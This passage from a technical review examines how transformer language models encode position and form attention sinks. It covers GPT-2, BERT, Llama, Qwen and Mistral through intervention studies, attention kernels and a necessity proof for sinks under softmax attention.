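The absolute encoding's one advantage in this setup is that its associations don't involve the characters, so they would still work for a character that never occurred in training. The relative model has no association for such a character. This weakness is specific to the relative encoding used here, since a T5 bias gives every token the same term for distance 1.

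### Two answers to one query

Wang and Sato also tested prompts in which the first and latest matches lead to different answers. They trained a relative-encoding network with about two million parameters on pairs of capitals and countries. In the test, a capital appeared several times with one unfamiliar partner, then several times with another, and then once on its own. The first match therefore always supported the first partner, and the latest match supported the second.

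Over 1,000 prompts for each mix, the network tended to output the partner that had appeared more often. The preference switched when the two counts were nearly equal, so neither the first nor the latest match had a clear advantage. On some prompts, the network output neither partner and instead gave an answer it had learned in training.

This happens because the network adds distance vectors only to the keys of the first layer, where the previous-token head is. The induction head in the second layer has no position term, so it averages over its matches, and the more frequent partner dominates the average. A relative encoding in the first layer doesn't by itself make a later head prefer recent matches.

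The accompanying theory does find a position effect when the previous-token head is weak. In a simple version of the construction, that head gives the previous token only $e/(t+e-1)$ of its attention at position $t$, where $e$ is about 2.718. The trace becomes fainter further into the text, which favors the first match. But the head's average at the later match also includes the earlier copy of the trigger, which favors the latest. With matches at positions $t_1$ and $t_2$, the later one scores higher only if

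$$t_2 - t_1 < \frac{t_1 + e - 1}{e}$$

If the first match is at position 10, the later one gets more attention only when it is at most four places away, and if the first match is at position 100, the limit is 37 places. The effect is small. Matches at positions 10 and 20 differ in score by 0.06, so the earlier one gets about 6% more attention. When the previous-token head is sharp, the effect disappears and only the counts matter.

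## Inside GPT-2 and BERT

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 heads each, and a learned table of 1,024 position vectors. On average, heads in its later layers put more than half of their attention on position 0, while most heads in its first layer favor nearby tokens. Both preferences depend partly on a constant that each head adds to all its queries. As in the theory, this component shared by all queries gives each position a score of its own.

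### How position 0 attracts attention

A GPT-2 head computes its query as $q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q$ and its key as $k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$. Training sets the biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, and they are the same at every position. Before scaling, the score is

$$q_i k_j^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Q b_K^\top$$

The two parts with $b_K$ don't contain $j$, so they add the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels them. The part with $x_i$ and $x_j$ compares the two tokens. That leaves

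$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

$\Delta_j$ depends on neither the token at position $i$ nor $i$ itself, so it raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that $\Delta_j$ is much larger at position 0 than elsewhere across the heads of most later layers. The cause begins with the position vector $p_0$, to which the first layer's feed-forward network $F$ adds its output, $F(p_0)$. Most of the 768 entries in $p_0 + F(p_0)$ are near zero, but entries 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

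These entries stay in the vector at position 0 as later layers add to it. In almost all of those layers, $b_Q W_K^\top$ is also largest at the same three entries, so its product with the vector at position 0 is large. The key a head computes from $p_0 + F(p_0)$ points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from the other processed position vectors tend to point away from it.

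In the real network, $F$ receives $p_0$ mixed with the token's embedding, and because $F$ is nonlinear, the effect of $p_0$ can depend on the token. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore ran the feed-forward network on each token with and without its position vector and compared the difference with $p_j + F(p_j)$. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) was above 0.99 at position 0, and its median was above 0.82 at every other position. When they included the first layer's attention and normalization, the median at position 0 fell to 0.76, so the approximation is good but not exact.

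### What the interventions rule out

To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed parts of the network and measured attention to position 0. They used 300 texts, 100 each of ordinary English, math problems and Python code, and cut every text to 40 tokens. They averaged the attention that the last 20 tokens give to position 0 over all heads in layers 4 to 11, counting from 1. They left out the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker. If these heads spread their attention evenly, position 0 would get about 3.4%.

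| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Give position 0 the position vector of position 1 | 1.7% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 0 and 1 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 55.7% |
| Remove the query bias in every layer | 25.1% |
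| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
| Set the key weights for the three large entries to zero | 36.7% |
| Set the key weights for three random entries to zero | 56.3% |

Erasing the first token's embedding hardly changes the attention sink, so the token's identity does not cause it. This also rules out the head searching for the first match, since there is no content left to match. Replacing only the first token's position vector removes the sink completely.

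Both swaps act on the output of the first feed-forward network. The processed-signal swap takes the component of position 0's output along $p_0 + F(p_0)$ and changes it to the direction for position 1, then does the reverse at position 1. The sink disappears from position 0. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that moving the signal moves the sink to the new position, and that swaps with later positions give qualitatively the same result.

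Doing the same with the raw directions $p_0$ and $p_1$ has almost no effect. $p_0$ still matters at the input, but by the time of the swap the feed-forward network has already converted it into the three large entries, so later heads must be using those entries rather than the original vector. The control may be weaker than it looks, though, because swapping the raw direction changes little if the network's output contains little of it to begin with.

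Removing the query bias more than halves the sink, but the remaining 25.1% is seven times the even share. Silencing the three entries in the keys leaves even more. The circuit therefore causes much of the sink in GPT-2 small, but not all of it, and Ran-Milo and colleagues do not identify the other causes. One candidate is the causal mask, which makes position 0 unusual even without a position vector. That might explain why 9.9% remains when the model has no position vectors.

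The texts were also short, so the percentages in the table don't show how strong the sink is in a full context window. A score 3.6 higher than every other token's gives position 0 about 56% of the attention among 30 tokens, but only 3.5% among 1,024. Other text lengths gave qualitatively the same results.

Ran-Milo and colleagues examined one finished model, so they can't say when the circuit forms in training or whether larger models have it. They also don't claim to know what the sink is for. They point out that sinks also appear in models with no query bias, no feed-forward networks or no position encoding, so those models must produce them in other ways.

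When several tokens match a head's query, this circuit makes the BOS token compete with them but doesn't break the tie between them. In the lamp example, it would raise the BOS token's score and leave the scores of *red*, *blue* and *green* unchanged, so something else would have to determine which color gets the most attention.

### A slope in the first layer

In the first layer, the query bias has nearly the opposite effect. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out the position preferences of GPT-2's first-layer heads from the weights alone, without running the model. They split the score into the four parts described earlier and two more that come from the query bias:

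$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ combines the query and key matrices, and $b$ is the query bias multiplied by the key matrix. GPT-2 normalizes each vector before attention, which introduces the divisor $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of the entries of $e_j + p_j$.

The term $b\,p_j^\top/\sigma_j$ depends only on $j$ and rises almost linearly through most of the table. This slope favors the latest match, and Kamoda and colleagues compare it to ALiBi. No one built it into GPT-2, so the model must have learned it.

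The position-to-position term $p_i W p_j^\top$ rises and falls in waves as $j$ changes, but it is also high for tokens near the current one. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms for a query at position 500 and applied the softmax, nearly all the weight fell on the closest tokens and the waves almost disappeared.

On web text, head 7 (heads are numbered from 0) behaved as predicted, with most of its attention on the nearest tokens. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token itself, because its content scores are higher for identical tokens. Before scaling, those scores range from about −50 to 100, while the head's position-to-position term ranges only from about −40 to 0, so a match can easily outweigh position.

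A preference for nearby tokens helps the model reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. GPT-2's tokenizer splits *sapiens* into *sap* and *iens*. In head 7, *sap* with a leading space has the highest content score for *iens* of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The slope directs the head's attention to a *sap* among the last few tokens rather than one in an earlier paragraph.

The two mixed terms contributed less than the others, which fits what Ke and colleagues found in BERT.

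Position 0 is an exception in this layer too. Its position vector has an unusually large spread, so $\sigma_0$ is large. The position score at $j = 0$ is negative before normalization, and dividing it by a larger number brings it closer to zero, above the scores of its neighbors. In a long text, however, the slope lifts the scores of recent tokens above that of position 0, and the softmax then gives position 0 little weight. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 therefore has a sink at position 0 in short contexts, which weakens as the text grows.

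The last row of the table is also unusual, with a very small spread. The likely explanation is undertraining. During training, GPT-2 never had to predict a token after position 1,023, and no later token could attend to that position, so its vector received almost no training signal.

### Why absolute vectors can act like distances

When the 1,024 position vectors are plotted along their three main directions, they form a helix. They turn in a circle and at the same time advance along an axis. In simplified form,

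$$p_j \approx (\rho\cos\omega j,\ \rho\sin\omega j,\ h\,j)$$

where $\rho$ is the radius, $\omega$ the angle per position and $h$ the advance per position. This shape can produce both of the components that Kamoda and colleagues found. If $W$ only rotates and scales the circular part, the product of two position vectors contains

$$\cos\omega i\,\cos\omega j + \sin\omega i\,\sin\omega j = \cos\omega(i-j)$$

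with a possible shift in angle. The query bias can read the position along the axis, which adds a term $a\,j$. As with ALiBi, a slope in $j$ is equivalent to a penalty on distance, so the position part of the score becomes

$$A\cos\bigl(\omega(i-j)+\varphi\bigr) - a\,(i-j)$$

Both terms now depend only on distance. A head with this score behaves the same way at positions 200 and 800, even though each vector it uses is tied to a specific position. Four numbers, $A$, $\omega$, $\varphi$ and $a$, determine the score, so it doesn't need a separate entry for every pair of positions.

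The slope also separates the scores of tokens that are a full turn of the helix apart. If a turn takes 300 tokens, the cosine alone would give a token 300 places back the same score as the current one. A slope of 0.02 per token would lower the earlier token's score by 6, reducing its weight to 0.25% of the current token's.

This invariance is only approximate. The architecture doesn't force $W$ to be a rotation, and any other matrix adds terms that depend on $i+j$. The first and last vectors also don't fit the pattern. Still, GPT-2 has learned a more regular structure than Wang and Sato's small network with absolute encoding.

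### Positional kernels

A positional kernel describes how a head would spread its attention if all tokens had the same content. To compute it, one splits each key into a position part $P_j$ and a content part $E_j$. The exponential in the softmax turns this sum into a product:

$$a_{ij} \propto e^{q_i \cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_k}} \cdot e^{q_i \cdot E_j/\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The kernel consists of the position factors divided by their sum. If two earlier tokens match the query equally well, their content factors are equal, so the head divides its attention between them in the ratio of their kernel values. Attention doesn't separate exactly into content and position factors, because normalization divides by a number that depends on both, but in GPT-2 small's first layer that number varies only between about 0.15 and 0.175.

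The 12 first-layer heads have three kinds of kernel:

| Kernel | Heads | Choice between two equal matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, mainly the last five tokens | 3, 4, 7 | strongly favors the latest |
| Slow decay | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | favors the latest if the matches are far apart |
| Close to even | 5, 11 | nearly averages them |

Six of the slowly decaying heads share a kernel that falls off exponentially over about 50 tokens. If that means a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, the slope is 0.02 per token, between the fifth and sixth of ALiBi's eight slopes. When two equally good matches split the attention, the later one would get 51.5% if they were three tokens apart and 95% if they were 150 apart. The theory predicts this behavior for a slope of limited size.

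Heads 1 and 5 make the best comparison because both attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. Head 1 favors nearby copies, while head 5 attends to copies almost equally wherever they are. Both heads are in the same layer and use the same position table, but each head's own weights determine whether position affects where it attends.

Content and position are harder to separate in later layers, but averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts still gives a rough kernel. These kernels fall into the same three groups. Sharp kernels are common in the third and fourth layers, while the known induction heads in the sixth layer have nearly even ones. Apart from attention to the first few tokens, which these estimates leave out, no group gives an earlier match more weight than a later one. GPT-2 small thus has heads that attend to position 0 and heads that give recent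 matches more weight, but the kernels show no evidence of heads that use a falling slope to select the first match.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

GPT-2 small singles out the previous token very well, which a slope of 0.02 per token can't do. In 69 of its 144 heads, the previous token receives more attention on average than the token at any other distance. Most of these heads are imprecise, but the sharpest, head 11 in the fifth layer, gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as the token at the next most favored distance.

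The previous-token heads in GPT-2 small don't seem to work simply by looking up the previous index in the position table. The model still works almost normally when each group of ten neighboring positions shares one averaged vector. It still repeats two words in the right order with more than 99% confidence, and its main previous-token heads keep nearly the same attention patterns. Performance breaks down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

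The finer positional information comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention broadly over earlier tokens, and the resulting averages change from one position to the next even where the position embeddings don't. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the sharp head in the fifth layer, even though the position embeddings are unchanged.

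One can isolate this later position signal by feeding the model 1,024 copies of a single word and subtracting the average vector. The remainder varies only with position and is almost the same for any word. It forms a second helix, with a different shape, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original table.

Early previous-token heads, such as head 2 in the third layer, use this signal to give later positions higher scores near the current token. On its own, this would give the current token the highest score. But these heads also give low scores to tokens that resemble the current one, so the previous position scores highest. In effect, they work like the rightmost heads of the theory, with low scores for the current token in place of a strict mask.

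The method makes a characteristic error when the same word appears twice in a row. The previous token then also resembles the current one, so it loses attention too.

A slope works better here than a peak at the desired index, because a cosine is almost flat near its maximum. If one turn takes 300 tokens, moving one token away from the peak lowers the wave by only 0.0002 of its height. On its steepest part, the same wave changes by 0.021 of its height per token, about 95 times as much. The head's query therefore points along the helix toward later positions, and the mask cuts off everything after the current token.

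Unlike the earlier, less precise heads, the sharp head in the fifth layer raises the previous token's score directly, by combining what those heads have already added to the vectors. Averaging the later position signal in groups of ten just before the third layer badly damages the early heads, but doing so just before the fifth layer has little effect on the sharp head.

GPT-2's most precise use of distance, attending to the previous token, depends on more than the position table. The table gives each token's approximate location, the causal mask adds information about the order of nearby tokens, and several layers combine the two to locate the previous token reliably. The evidence comes from one small model, and mostly from individual prompts.

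### The start and the end in BERT

BERT has a learned position table but no causal mask. It places a classification token, [CLS], at the start of each input and a separator, [SEP], after each passage. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) compared BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a related multilingual model, with decoder models that use RoPE. They ran most of their tests on 500 Wikipedia sentences about science and mathematics, each 6 to 50 tokens long.

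In the early layers of both BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, every head that specialized in a single token specialized in the start token. In BERT's middle layers and XLM-RoBERTa's late layers, every such head specialized in the end token. XLM-RoBERTa had 77 of these specialized heads out of 384. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the pattern to absolute encoding, which in their view marks positions explicitly and so supports one reference point at each end of the text.

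The comparison can't establish that the position encoding is the cause, because both models with absolute vectors lack a causal mask and all the models with RoPE have one. Under a causal mask, no earlier token can attend to the last one, whatever the encoding. GPT-2 separates the two factors, since it has both absolute vectors and a causal mask. Its strongest sinks are at the start of the text and occur in later layers, where BERT's heads have shifted their attention to [SEP].

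The special tokens are a second confound. BERT always has [CLS] at index 0, so a head could find it by position, content or both. The end token's index varies with sentence length, so no single row of the position table can mark it. A head that attends to it reliably must recognize the token itself or a signal that earlier layers derived from it. Absolute encoding could therefore explain the attention to the start, but it doesn't explain the attention to the end well.

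Earlier work supports an explanation based on content. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. That token appears twice in most of the 128-token inputs, so evenly spread attention would give the two copies about 1.6% in total. One copy sits between the two passages, so attention to [SEP] isn't necessarily attention to the end of the text.

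One possible reason for the preference, according to the same analysis, is that BERT's training hides random words but never [CLS] or [SEP], so both are always available. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] barely affect BERT's output. Heads may therefore attend to [SEP] when no other token is useful, much as GPT-2's heads may use position 0.

The pattern of attention across layers also varies between studies. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites a finding that early layers attend more to [CLS], middle layers to [SEP], and final layers to periods and commas, which can occur anywhere in a text. On program code, *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found little attention to either special token, and more to [SEP] than to [CLS] in every layer. If the position embedding table alone directed early heads to [CLS] at index 0, they should have favored it on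 code too.

Moving [SEP] into the middle of the text, or removing it, would be a more direct test. If the attention followed the token, the token's content would be the cause. To test attention to the start, one could leave [CLS] in place and change only its position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues used the same method on GPT-2.

### When a text starts at a later index

With an absolute encoding, an experimenter can change a text's position vectors without changing its words. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* with 11 models from the GPT-2, OPT, BART and RoBERTa families, all of which have learned position tables. With a shift of 100, a sentence that normally starts at index 1 starts at index 101. The distances between its words stay the same, and no text fills the gap. A model that had learned only relative distances would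 give the same results after the shift.

At first the shift applied to every token, and all the models did poorly. Keeping the first special token at its usual index improved all of them significantly, so Sinha and colleagues used that arrangement for their results and put a second special token just before the sentence. In GPT-2, position 0 therefore kept its own vector, which should have left the sink circuit intact, so the remaining damage must have another cause.

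One test used 67,000 sentence pairs, each pairing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model gets a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Scores fell sharply with the shift for every family except RoBERTa, and the models with a causal mask did worst. For more than 70% of sentences, GPT-2 had its lowest prediction error with no shift.

Given *The capital of France is*, GPT-2 medium continues with *Paris*. With the special tokens in front and a shift of 10, it continues with *the*. The second case also adds the special tokens, so the shift may not be the only cause.

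Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six language tasks, and shifting the positions reduced accuracy more in the larger models. Putting five worked examples in the prompt made the losses smaller, but they still ranged from 2% to 40%. The decline was irregular, and many prompts gave their best accuracy at a nonzero shift.

Fine-tuning didn't remove the models' dependence on the starting index either. Models fine-tuned at one shift did worse at the others. Even when training and test used the same shift, they did worse than with no shift.

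The shift test changes more than the indices, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near invariance of GPT-2's first-layer kernels. In ordinary training, a token at index 500 has 500 tokens before it, but in a sentence shifted by 500 it has only a few. The position table then indicates a late position, while the averages that depend on the causal mask indicate an early one. This combination did not occur in GPT-2's training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of this kind is the likely reason models with a causal mask do worst.

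RoBERTa's results fit that explanation. It also learns a table of absolute positions, but it has no causal mask to supply a conflicting signal, and its scores held up well when positions were shifted. An absolute table alone therefore does not make a model fragile under a shift.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how far away heads attend, on average, in 5,000 sentences. Shifting the position indices by 100, 200 or 300 changed this distance drastically in every layer of GPT-2. The distance changed less in BART and was much more stable in RoBERTa. Some of GPT-2's heads therefore attend to different tokens when only the indices change.

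The measure is an average distance, so it can't show whether a head switched from the latest match to the first. A head whose position term is a perfectly straight slope would still attend to the same word among *red*, *blue* and *green* after a shift. Repeating the shift test on texts with several equally good matches, and recording which one each head attends to, would show how close GPT-2's heads come to this behavior.

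## Inside models with relative encodings

Models that encode position only as the distance between tokens also attend heavily to the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, which uses RoPE, almost 80% of the attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Such models have no position vector to mark index 0, and none of the standard distance terms can single out that position in a long text.

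### Two routes for absolute position

In their 2026 study of absolute position, Ruscio and colleagues examined three families of models that use RoPE: Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They describe two ways absolute position can affect attention.

One source of absolute position information is the softmax denominator. For a query at index $i$ it has $i+1$ terms, so the attention weights depend on $i$ even when the scores don't. The encoding determines how quickly this effect fades as $i$ grows. With an ALiBi slope of 1/2 and equal content scores, the denominator comes within 1% of its limit after ten tokens, and from then on the weights barely depend on $i$. The denominator can help later layers estimate how far into the text the query is, but it can't make a head prefer position 0 to another token.

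The other route can. Under a causal mask, position 0 attends only to itself, with a weight of 1. Leaving out normalization, its vector changes from one layer to the next by

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\bigl(x_0^{(\ell)} + x_0^{(\ell)} W_V W_O\bigr)$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the heads' output back into the model's vectors and $F_\ell$ is the feed-forward step. No other token enters the formula, so the vector at position 0 is a fixed function of the token there. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was identical across eight prompts that had only the BOS token in common, at every layer that Ruscio and colleagues checked. Its length grew from 1.1 at the input to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the typical length at later positions.

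A later head can find a vector this unusual by its content, without information about its index. GPT-2's later heads find position 0 in a similar way, but in GPT-2 the three large entries come from the position vector.

The next few positions are unusual too. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) plotted the second layer's outputs in Llama 2 for 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The outputs for roughly the first 25 tokens fell in regions far from those for all later tokens, although the model has no absolute encoding.

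### How much position leaks into the scores

To measure the leak, Ruscio and colleagues fitted two models to each head's scores. The first had a separate parameter for each distance, so it could fit any effect of distance. The second added the indices $i$ and $j$, and the measure is the extra share of the variance that the indices explain. Because the model already accounts for distance, the indices add only a linear trend along the text, so the measure can miss effects of other shapes.

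The highest value for any head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. Averages over all heads were between 0.01 and 0.02. In Llama, random tokens gave about the same average as ordinary text, so the leak doesn't depend on what the text means.

Most of it occurs near the start. For queries at positions 0 to 4, the average was between 0.25 and 0.31 in the three models. It fell to about 0.03 at positions 12 to 24, and to 0.003 from position 200 on. The denominator should cause this pattern, because each new term changes a short sum more than a long one.

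Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask from the trained models, so that every query had the same number of terms in its denominator. The average leak fell to 35% of its original value in Llama 3.2 3B, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the drop to the denominator and the remaining leak to position information in the vectors.

The direction of this result is clearer than the split. In the same study's layer-by-layer results, about 50% to 90% of the leak remained in Mistral, which is incompatible with an overall figure of 12%. The regression also uses scores from before the softmax, which a head's own denominator can't affect. The mask's share could reach those scores only through the output of earlier layers, which also changes in other ways when the mask is removed.

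Turning off RoPE's rotation made the leak two to three times larger, so the rotation partly hides the position information in the vectors.

The BOS token accounts for some of that information. With the causal mask removed, giving position 0 the embedding of a random token lowered the leak at the first five positions by 40%. But without the mask, position 0 also attends to the rest of the text, so the test doesn't isolate what happens in normal use, where position 0 attends only to itself. The heads that attend most to the sink don't carry most of the leak. Switching off the top 52 in Llama 3.2 1B reduced the average leak by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

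### Moving the BOS token

In most texts the BOS token is also the first token, so attention to it could depend on its identity or its position. Ruscio and colleagues separated the two by moving BOS to position 8. For each position they recorded the highest average attention any head gave it. At position 8 this was 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.94 in Mistral, so the sink had followed the token. Qwen 2.5 doesn't put a BOS token at the start of its texts, and its value at position 0 was 1.00 with an ordinary word there.

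In GPT-2, by contrast, Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the sink by replacing the position vector, not the token.

Ruscio and colleagues conclude that in models with RoPE the sink belongs to a token rather than to a position, but this is too strong for Llama. After they moved BOS, some head in Llama 3.2 1B still gave position 0 an average attention weight of 0.59. This must have been a different head from the one that gave position 8 an average of 0.92, because a head's weights sum to one.

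A larger test showed the same double pattern. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens. They counted the heads that gave a position more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Model | First token, normal text | First token, BOS moved | BOS at its new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
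| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

In the two Llama models, the first position remained an attention sink without the BOS token, and moving BOS to another position created a second sink there. In Mistral, the sink depended much more on BOS.

When Ruscio and colleagues replaced BOS in Llama 3.2 1B with a random uncommon word, attention to position 0 fell below 0.05. This doesn't fit the finding in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) that 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had sinks at the first token on texts made entirely of random tokens. The models differ in size, and the choice of words may matter too.

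Differences in training could explain why some models depend on BOS and others don't. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token fixed at the start of every training sequence. The model trained with BOS had sinks in 91% of its heads. Leaving BOS out of the test texts reduced this to 0.05% and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The model trained without BOS had sinks in 65% of its heads, at whatever token came first. Mistral's results resemble those of the model trained with BOS, and Llama's resemble those of the model trained without it, but neither Kiya's group nor Ruscio's traced the difference to training.

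Training can also move the sink away from the first token. When Gu and colleagues put the same token at the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink formed there. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, found that a fixed token attracted the sink when it was near the start, but when it was at about the sixteenth position or later, the sink stayed on the first token.

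### Does RoPE favor position 0?

RoPE leaves the query and key at index 0 unrotated. Ruscio and colleagues, who compared BERT with RoPE models in a 2025 paper, argued that this gives the first token a computational advantage. They wrote that the rotation grows with each later token, so those tokens' queries stay more similar to the first key than to other keys.

But the lack of rotation can't be the reason by itself, because RoPE scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that shifting all indices by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. If the indices started at 100 instead of 0, RoPE would rotate the first key too, but every score would stay the same in exact arithmetic.

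Kiya and colleagues tested the claim by rotating only the first key, as if it stood at a random later index. Unlike shifting the whole text, this changes the first token's scores. The texts had no BOS token. The share of heads with a sink at the first token barely changed in four of the five models. It fell from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama 2 7B, for example, and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2 7B. In Mistral it rose from 3.4% to 15.3%. The texts were only 64 tokens long, and the test didn't change the queries, so it doesn't rule out every influence of RoPE.

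The 2025 paper also predicted that scaled versions of RoPE, which use smaller angles, would weaken the first token's advantage. In Qwen 2.5, several tokens would each receive 10% to 15% of the attention. But the scores still depend only on distance when the angles are smaller, and the 2026 study found a head in Qwen 2.5 3B that gave position 0 an average of 99% of its attention.

The geometry of the keys suggests why rotation matters so little. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that in models with RoPE, queries and keys form clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so most of their dot products are negative. The first token's key lies near the origin, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. Because this key is so short, rotating it can't change its score much.

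A token with a score near zero receives most of the attention when all the other scores are strongly negative. If the first token scores 0 and each of 1,023 others scores −10, the first receives about 96% of the attention. If one of the others scored 5 instead, the first token's share would fall to about 0.7%. The head therefore attends to the first token by default, and to another token only when that token matches well.

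In texts longer than those used in training, RoPE's rotation can spread the clusters until they overlap. Some products then become positive, and attention to the first token decays to zero. This attention remains stable in models without RoPE, so RoPE does not create the sink.

Kiya and colleagues instead tested whether the mask causes the sink. They forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token always must. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 51% in Qwen2 7B and 47% in Pythia 1B, an older open model. In Mistral it rose only from 4% to 15%.

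They suggest that a sink forms because the token's attention output is unmixed. A token that attends only to itself receives a single value vector, while every later token receives an average of several. To test this without changing the attention weights, they gave the models one word repeated many times, with a different word inserted near the start. Every copy before the inserted word also receives an unmixed value, because all the values available to it are the same. In three of the five models, those copies consistently developed the huge vectors typical of a sink, and the copies after the inserted word didn't. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect was weaker and depended on which words were used.

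### Sinks with every encoding, and with none

Finished models differ in many ways besides their encoding. Gu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training small Llama-style models that differed only in their encoding. Each model had 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, and was trained on 5 billion tokens. The researchers counted a sink when the first token received more than 30% of a head's attention on average. The test texts had 64 tokens and no BOS.

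| Encoding | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Fixed absolute vectors | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute vectors | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| T5 bias | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |

Sinks formed in every model, including the one with no position encoding. Gu and colleagues conclude that the encoding doesn't affect whether they emerge.

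The position encoding may affect how many heads have attention sinks. With absolute position vectors, about 26 of the 80 heads had a sink, compared with about 15 under RoPE. The position table could have caused this difference, but the comparison gives only one figure per encoding and doesn't show variation between runs. Other training choices had effects at least as large. Raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink under RoPE from 18% to 41%. The figure for the T5 bias means little because that model trained badly.

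Another experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that heads were responding to the vector at position 0 rather than to its distance. They trained models in which each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens. The first token of the text was a sink for as long as it stayed in the window, but once it dropped out, the farthest visible token usually didn't take its place.

The causal mask also favors early tokens in a way that attention weights don't show. Suppose that, in a sequence of three tokens, every head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows. After one layer, the third token's output contains a third of each token. After two layers the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, because the first token has already contributed to every position the third one attends to. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this accumulation grows with depth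 and counteracts the decay with distance that RoPE can cause within a single layer. A model's output can therefore depend most on early tokens even if none of its heads gives them more weight than other tokens.

### What sinks are for

A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so it always has to attend to something. When no token is useful, the head can still add almost nothing by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In their example, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

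*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require this behavior. In the task it analyzes, each sequence contains one trigger token. The network must output the average of all tokens since BOS at the trigger and zero at every other position. The argument for one layer goes roughly as follows.

- BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector must be zero.
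- The next token, $x$, can attend to BOS and to itself. If it gives BOS the weight $a$, its output is $(1-a)\,v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is its own value.
- If $x$ isn't the trigger, this output must be zero, so either $v(x) = 0$ or $a = 1$.
- If $v(x)$ were zero for many different tokens, the network couldn't report them when a trigger came. Hence $a$ must be close to 1.

The full theorem shows that as the network's worst error goes to zero, the attention that non-trigger tokens at every position give to BOS approaches 100%, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For networks of several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained network with four layers of four heads, one head gave BOS almost no attention while others had strong sinks.

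The proof depends on the normalization. If attention weights are instead the positive parts of the scores, divided by the number of tokens, a head can set them all to zero. Ran-Milo constructs a network with this kind of attention that solves the task without attending to BOS, and the networks he trained with it had no sinks either.

Two experiments by Gu and colleagues support the same explanation in models trained on real text. In one, they gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero. The sink moved to that key in 73% of heads and vanished from the first token. In the other, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently. In billion-parameter models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

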